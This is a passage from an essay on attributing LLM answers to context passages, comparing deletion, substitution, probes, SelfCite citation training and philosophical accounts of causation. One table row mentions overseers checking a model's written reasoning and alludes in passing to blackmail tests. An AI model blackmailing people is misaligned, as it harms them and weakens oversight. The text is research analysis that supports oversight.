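A model may be right to keep its verdict, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22% of answers changed. But they left the surrounding text in place, and a model could reasonably have based its answer on that. The study gives good reason not to treat a named authority as proof that the answer depended on it, but less reason to think the models ignored the law.

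### Using a text and using its knowledge

Trinh and colleagues distinguish between whether the text of a passage contributed to an answer and whether the knowledge in it did. The two are equivalent if the passage is the model's only source of a fact. If the model also has the fact in its weights, deleting the passage removes the text but leaves the knowledge available.

The first chapter described their measures of necessity and sufficiency in words. If A is the model's accuracy under each condition, the formulas are

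gain = A(all passages) − A(no passages)

sufficiency = [A(top passages only) − A(no passages)] / gain

necessity = [A(all passages) − A(all except the top passages)] / gain

The combined score is √(sufficiency × necessity), so a method needs high values of both to score well. For TracLLM's results in the first chapter, it is 0.66.

To control what a model knows, Trinh and colleagues built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each has six passages: three from texts on which they trained the model further, and three from texts they held back. The training worked. Without any passages, accuracy rose from 42% to 77% in Llama-3-8B and from 54% to 97% in Qwen3-8B. They then tested four attribution methods on these two models and Qwen3-32B. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with each method's top three passages:

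| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Agreement between rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The last column shows how closely a method's ranking of the passages in the original model matches its ranking in the trained one. The score gives most weight to the top places, and identical rankings score 1. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all three models. By my calculation, two random rankings of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so the lowest scores are close to no agreement. A model trained on unrelated text would be a useful control, because any further training might change the rankings somewhat.

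Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training texts, assuming that the model already knew the content of passages with low scores. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This shows that the scores can't separate the two groups of passages, but the labels record only whether the model had trained on a passage, not whether it answered from memory. It might well have read the answer in a passage it had also trained on. The researchers also tested only questions that the trained model could answer with no passages. Deleting any one passage, from either group, should then barely affect the answer, so a method based on deletion has almost no effect to measure.

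### Should a supporting passage keep its score?

Trinh and colleagues treat the change in rankings as a fault. In their view, a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes even if the model already knows the fact, so the passage's attribution should stay the same.

A defender of deletion would reject this. Suppose a model that has never encountered a drug gives the leaflet's dose with probability 0.95 when it has the leaflet and 0.05 when it doesn't. The leave-one-out score is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. After the model is trained on the drug's documentation, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.90, and the score is 0.06. The score falls because removing the leaflet now makes much less difference, so a method that still returned 2.94 would be wrong about the effect of removing it.

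When the model changes, the leaflet still supports the answer. If the score should measure that support, there is no need to run the model with passages missing. Trinh and colleagues themselves describe an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together, so it is hard to see why changing the model should leave the score unchanged.

Their premise is more plausible as a claim about origin. The trained model might still copy the dose from the leaflet, with its memory as a backup. But training can also change which source a model uses. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models on exam questions accompanied by eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's field later did better when given supporting documents, but worse when given misleading documents or none. Training that puts facts into a model's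 weights could plausibly shift it towards memory instead. If it did, the scores from a perfect measure of origin would have to change too.

I think the defender is right about what deletion measures, though a reader who wants to check the answer still needs to see the leaflet.

### Reading the source from the activations

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, leave the context alone and try to identify the source from the model's activations. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained on internal vectors. Their main probe computes

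P(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a weighted average of the vectors from all layers at the first word of the answer, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability.

The probe was trained on examples in which the model could get a name from only one source, its memory or a Wikipedia passage. If the model could recall the name, the researchers removed it from the passage. Otherwise, they left it in. On new examples, the probe scored about 0.92 out of 1 in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier given only the passages scored about 0.66, so the wording alone revealed the source in some cases but not most.

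The researchers then gave the models questions they could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. Deletion would give almost the opposite result, because the models had already answered these questions correctly without the passage. The two results are compatible if the models usually read the answer from the passage but could have answered correctly without it.

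The substitution results of Abbas and colleagues support the same conclusion. They attributed 92% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 84% of those from Llama-3.1-8B to the passages. Brink and colleagues studied models from the same two families, but the comparison is rough because the substitution test also included facts that the models may not have known.

A clear advantage of a probe over an intervention is that it examines the run that produced the answer, with the true passage in place. The chapter on substitution described two imaginary models, one that always copies the dose from the leaflet and one that answers from memory unless the leaflet disagrees. No change to the leaflet could distinguish them, but a probe might, if copying and remembering leave different traces.

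None of the probe's training examples had both sources available, so it is hard to know whether the probe is right when they are. It may respond partly to whether the answer appears in the context. When Brink and colleagues used paragraphs that contained the answer in an unrelated sentence, the linear probe's score dropped to 0.724, and that of a more complex probe dropped to 0.541, close to chance. A relevant passage always contains the answer, so this sensitivity could inflate the 87.1%. But with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't simply react to the presence of a passage.

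A probe also can't show that the model uses the pattern it detects, because the pattern might accompany copying without contributing to it. One could test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model switches between the leaflet's dose and a different remembered one. One could also train two models to behave like the imaginary pair and see whether the probe distinguishes them.

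### Rewarding citations for their effects

Developers can also train models to cite the passages that affected their answers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if deleting the cited sentences E makes the statement r less likely, and if r remains likely when E is all that is left of the context C:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

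reward = necessity + sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

For each statement, the model generates ten possible citations, and the method keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer these citations to its original ones.

The combined reward handles redundant sources fairly well. In the Belcor pump example from an earlier chapter, the pump's pressure appears in both a manual and a bulletin. If the answer has a probability of 0.99 with either document and 0.01 with neither, citing only the manual scores 0, because the answer is just as probable with the bulletin alone. Citing both scores log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, and citing an irrelevant page scores −4.6. The method would therefore cite both documents, which is probably what a reader would want.

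SelfCite has more difficulty with facts the model already knows. If the model gives "40 mg" a probability of 0.96 when it sees only the leaflet, citing the leaflet scores 0.06 and citing an irrelevant page scores −0.06. The leaflet still scores higher, but the gap is so small that the wording of some other page could easily reverse the order. Trinh and colleagues criticise SelfCite for treating such scores as direct evidence of a passage's contribution. This criticism is weaker than it might be, because SelfCite only compares citations for the same statement and doesn't need the scores to mean the same thing across statements.

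On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the model's citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 when it also chose among ten candidates. The researchers rewarded dependence, but GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The improvement shows that dependence and support often go together on documents like these, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. It doesn't show that the citations became better at identifying where the answers came from.

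The reward can also encourage a model to cite too much. Without a correction for length, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9. Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when these were shorter than the preferred ones, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer longer citations. With this correction, precision rose to 82.3.

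When SelfCite picks among candidate citations, it does so after the model has written the statement. Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a separate step after the answer unfaithful by design. But a citation chosen afterwards can still identify a passage that the statement depended on.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest a different reward that penalises a model whenever its citation follows planted words. That should discourage word matching, but a model could avoid the penalty by always citing the most relevant document, even if it hadn't used that document. Training on documents about invented subjects would at least ensure that the answers came from the context during training, though the model might still cite a familiar document later after answering from memory.

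## Is one counterfactual the right one?

Trinh and colleagues and the defender of deletion disagree about whether a leaflet should keep its attribution score once the model has learned the dose. More runs of the model wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides could already agree on every probability. They disagree about what "the leaflet contributed to the answer" means when nobody has named an alternative to the leaflet. Philosophers have much the same disagreement about the word "cause".

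### Contextualism: the conversation supplies the alternatives

Schaffer defends causal contextualism, the view that "c caused e" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even when the events are the same. He holds that the sentence is incomplete on its own, and that the question people are asking supplies an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect. This gives the four-place form described in the second chapter.

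One of his examples, from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, is a famine in India. A peasant may call the drought the cause, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not building up reserves and treats the drought as a background condition. In another example, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, visitors from Venus see a forest fire and say that oxygen in the atmosphere caused it. Forest rangers would deny this, because they take oxygen for granted and want to know what ignited the fire.

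Opponents usually reply that "oxygen caused the fire" is true for the rangers too, but pointless to say, so the difference is one of pragmatics, meaning what is appropriate to say in a conversation. Schaffer has three objections. First, irrelevant truths don't sound false. When Kierkegaard's madman keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", nobody disputes that it is, but the rangers do dispute the claim about oxygen. Second, the rangers even assert that oxygen did *not* cause the fire. If the original claim were merely an irrelevant truth, this denial would be both irrelevant and false. Third, speakers can normally cancel a misleading hint. Someone who praises a job candidate's handwriting can add that they don't mean she is a poor philosopher. But adding "I don't mean that the lightning played no role" doesn't make the oxygen claim any more acceptable to the rangers.

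Schaffer admits that he can't explain how a conversation supplies two alternatives. A question normally provides one set of possible answers. Suppose a king eats soup and dies, and people ask whether the two events are connected. They already know that he ate soup and that he died, so their question provides no alternative to either event. Schaffer suggests that causal claims might always raise the double question "What happened, and why?", but he has no independent evidence for this. This is a serious gap in a theory of how English works, but a researcher can avoid the problem by writing both alternatives down.

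Schaffer would therefore need to know who was asking before judging the claim "the leaflet caused the answer '40 mg'". The claim is true if a pharmacist is worried about a misprint of 60 mg, but false, or nearly so, if a developer wants to know whether the model could have answered without the leaflet.

### Invariantism: the facts settle it

Montminy and Russo think that a causal claim has the same truth value in every conversation, apart from borderline cases. On their account, "c causes e" is true if both events happened and at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e. The complete absence of c is always a relevant alteration, and so is everything between c and its absence. If an assassin puts 10 mg of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 mg, 8 mg and so on down to none.

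Norms, which can be statistical, functional, social, moral or prudential, add further alterations. An alteration is relevant if it would have happened because of any one of them. A gardener's failure to water the flowers caused them to wilt, because the gardener was supposed to water them. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but no norm required her to, so her failure isn't a cause. Montminy and Russo accept that such norms reflect human interests, but they mean general interests, not those of the people talking.

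They doubt that the rangers would deny that oxygen was *a* cause of the fire, as opposed to *the* cause. For other denials they offer a pragmatic explanation. "Roger is not going to die", said about a scraped knee, is literally false because Roger is mortal, but listeners accept it because they take it to mean that he won't die from the scraped knee. A literally false denial of a causal claim could sound true in the same way.

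They also have a good counterexample to Schaffer's theory. Suppose the assassin used 5 mg of poison after considering 10 mg, and 10 mg is the only alternative anyone has in mind. The victim would have died either way, so the theory implies that one could truly say the 5 mg didn't cause the death, which nobody would say. The same goes for a leaflet about an invented drug. If people are discussing two printings of it that differ only in layout, the choice of printing makes no difference to the answer, but it would be absurd to conclude that the leaflet didn't cause the answer.

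The leaflet for the familiar drug is a harder case for Montminy and Russo. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it still answers "40 mg" when the leaflet is missing or the number is garbled. A garbled number is arguably a state between the leaflet and no leaflet. Only the 60 mg leaflet changes the answer, so the verdict depends on whether that is a relevant alteration. Unlike a smaller dose of poison, which is a step towards no poison, a leaflet with another number isn't a step towards no leaflet. A norm doesn't obviously make the alteration relevant either, since leaflets are supposed to give the right dose, which is 40 mg. On this reading, the leaflet isn't a cause of the answer. However, Montminy and Russo also count slight differences in the manner of an event as relevant, and someone might call one changed digit slight, which would reverse the verdict.

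They might reasonably give no verdict. They say their conditions would need revising for overdetermination and preemption, and a model that copies the dose from its context but could otherwise have recalled it from memory is a case of preemption. So they may be right that there is a fact of the matter, but their theory doesn't yet identify it in this case.

A researcher would learn little even from a clear "yes", because it means only that some relevant alteration would have changed the answer. The olanzapine document was a cause of GPT-4o's answer by this standard, but the researcher still wouldn't know which other doses the model would have repeated.

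### Choosing the normal alternative

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, take a position between these two. They start from cases that have the same pattern of counterfactual dependence but that people judge differently. In one, two bodyguards want to fake a foiled poisoning. The first puts an antidote in a drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. The victim survives, and most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. The backup assassin case from the chapter on redundant sources has the same structure, yet most people call the first assassin's poison a cause of death.

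Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. Causation then comes in degrees, and what we call "the" cause is the best candidate. Two people with different rankings can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about the causes. For example, when a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather after a neighbour neglects to water them, some authors count the neglect as a cause and others count only the weather. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which norms should determine the ranking.

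This works well when something has gone wrong. If a misprinted leaflet gives 400 mg and the model repeats it, the normal alternative is the correct leaflet, and comparing the two shows the effect of the misprint. It works less well when the leaflet is correct, because the normal alternative then depends on the setting. Most people who ask a general chatbot about a dose don't attach a leaflet, so the normal alternative there is no leaflet. In a pharmacy system that always retrieves one, it may be last year's edition. In both settings, normality still gives a reason to discount the garbled page, unless the system often reads bad scans.

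### Baselines for other models

Researchers who explain predictions about loans or job applicants face the same choice. They often use Shapley values to score features such as income, and they have to choose a reference case, or baseline, that supplies the replacement for a "missing" feature.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model that recommends movers to a removal company. It accepts an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. The scores below explain why it accepted such a man, using their invented distribution of applicants:

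| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Score for being male | Score for lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

KernelSHAP, a popular method, would give these averages as its scores. They make lifting look nine times as important as sex, although the model treats the two requirements alike. Someone checking for discrimination should compare the man with a woman who lifts equally well. In that comparison, his sex accounts for the whole difference, but the average gives it no weight because no such woman applied.

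Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose references that fit the question. If automatic grading software gives an essay a B+, the student should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. In another example, a model rejected a high-income borrower's application. When they compared it with all applications, income, credit score and debt ratio each scored 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications, the three scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The change is modest, and the number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons, but the first comparison misses three factors that separated this application from accepted ones.

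Averaging can also hide effects that cancel. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals, the hour of day had an average score of only 3, yet it had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Averaging over many replacement passages could hide a passage's effect in the same way.

Some psychological evidence supports choosing references to suit the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that people explain events by answering "Why P rather than Q?"

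### Letting the purpose decide

If the question should determine the comparison, the three kinds of reader from the first chapter need different edits:

| Who is asking | Question | Suitable edit | How another edit misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Would a misprint have reached me? | Substitution of a plausible wrong dose | Deletion gives an effect of 0.06, so the patient thinks a misprint would do little harm |
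| Developer | Can the system do without this leaflet? | Deletion, or the page that would take its place | Substitution gives 0.88, so the developer keeps a page that adds six percentage points |
| Overseer | Did the written reasoning affect the decision? | Resampling | Handwritten edits show almost no effect, as in the blackmail tests, so the overseer stops reading the reasoning |

Purpose doesn't settle every detail of the test. The patient still has to specify the misprint, since a model may repeat one wrong dose and reject another. The developer needs results for many drugs, because a model may answer from memory about a famous drug but need the leaflet for an obscure one. And resampling won't help the overseer much if the model almost always writes the same line.

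An investigator may want to know where the dose in a past answer came from, rather than what would happen if the text changed. As discussed in the chapter on substitution, a model that copied the dose from the leaflet and one that remembered it may respond identically to every edit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. To tell the two models apart, the investigator would have to examine or change their internal activations.

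People may also choose the purpose after seeing the results. Suppose a publisher accuses a company of building a medical chatbot on unlicensed leaflets. The company could report the effect of 0.06 and the publisher the effect of 0.88, and both figures would be correct. Stating the question before running the model makes this harder. Reporting both comparisons is better if readers with opposing interests will use the result.

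### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and then checking that the method measures it. They sort claims by Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, with counterfactuals at the top.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supported. One typical paper used activation patching and then called its result "the circuit" for a task, although other circuits might have done the same job. The exact share of such claims is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main labelling, and when seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also treat the verb "encodes" inconsistently, placing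 it at the highest level in their labelling rules but at the lowest in their checklist for authors. This weakens the statistic but, if anything, supports their advice, because "relies on" is at least as ambiguous as "encodes".

A drop of six percentage points when a researcher deletes the leaflet is evidence about an intervention, whereas the claim that a particular patient would have got a different answer without the leaflet is a counterfactual about one run. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for prompt edits, at least if the system stored its random draws and a researcher can reuse them.

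### A complete reliance claim

A complete claim states the text and its alternative, the output and its alternative, what stayed fixed, and the size of the effect. Here are two for the 40 mg leaflet:

| Part of the claim | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The leaflet | "40 mg" in the leaflet |
| Alternative text | No leaflet | "60 mg" in the leaflet |
| Output | "40 mg" | "40 mg" |
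| Alternative output | Anything else | "60 mg" |
| Held fixed | Model, instructions and question | Model, instructions, question and the rest of the leaflet |
| Effect | "40 mg" falls from 0.96 to 0.90 | "40 mg" falls from 0.96 to 0.08, and "60 mg" rises from 0.01 to 0.85 |

If the model reasons before it answers, the claim must also state whether the researcher kept the old reasoning. This choice made a large difference in the second chapter's example.

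Schaffer could accept both columns, since they name all the alternatives. Montminy and Russo could too, because their definition depends on what would have happened under particular alterations. Schaffer would still disagree with them about whether "the leaflet caused the answer" is complete.

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues adds two useful items, where the result applies and which other explanations remain possible. For the substitution column, a researcher might write that the result covers one model, one drug and one wording of the question, and that the model may have taken the dose from memory when given the true leaflet.
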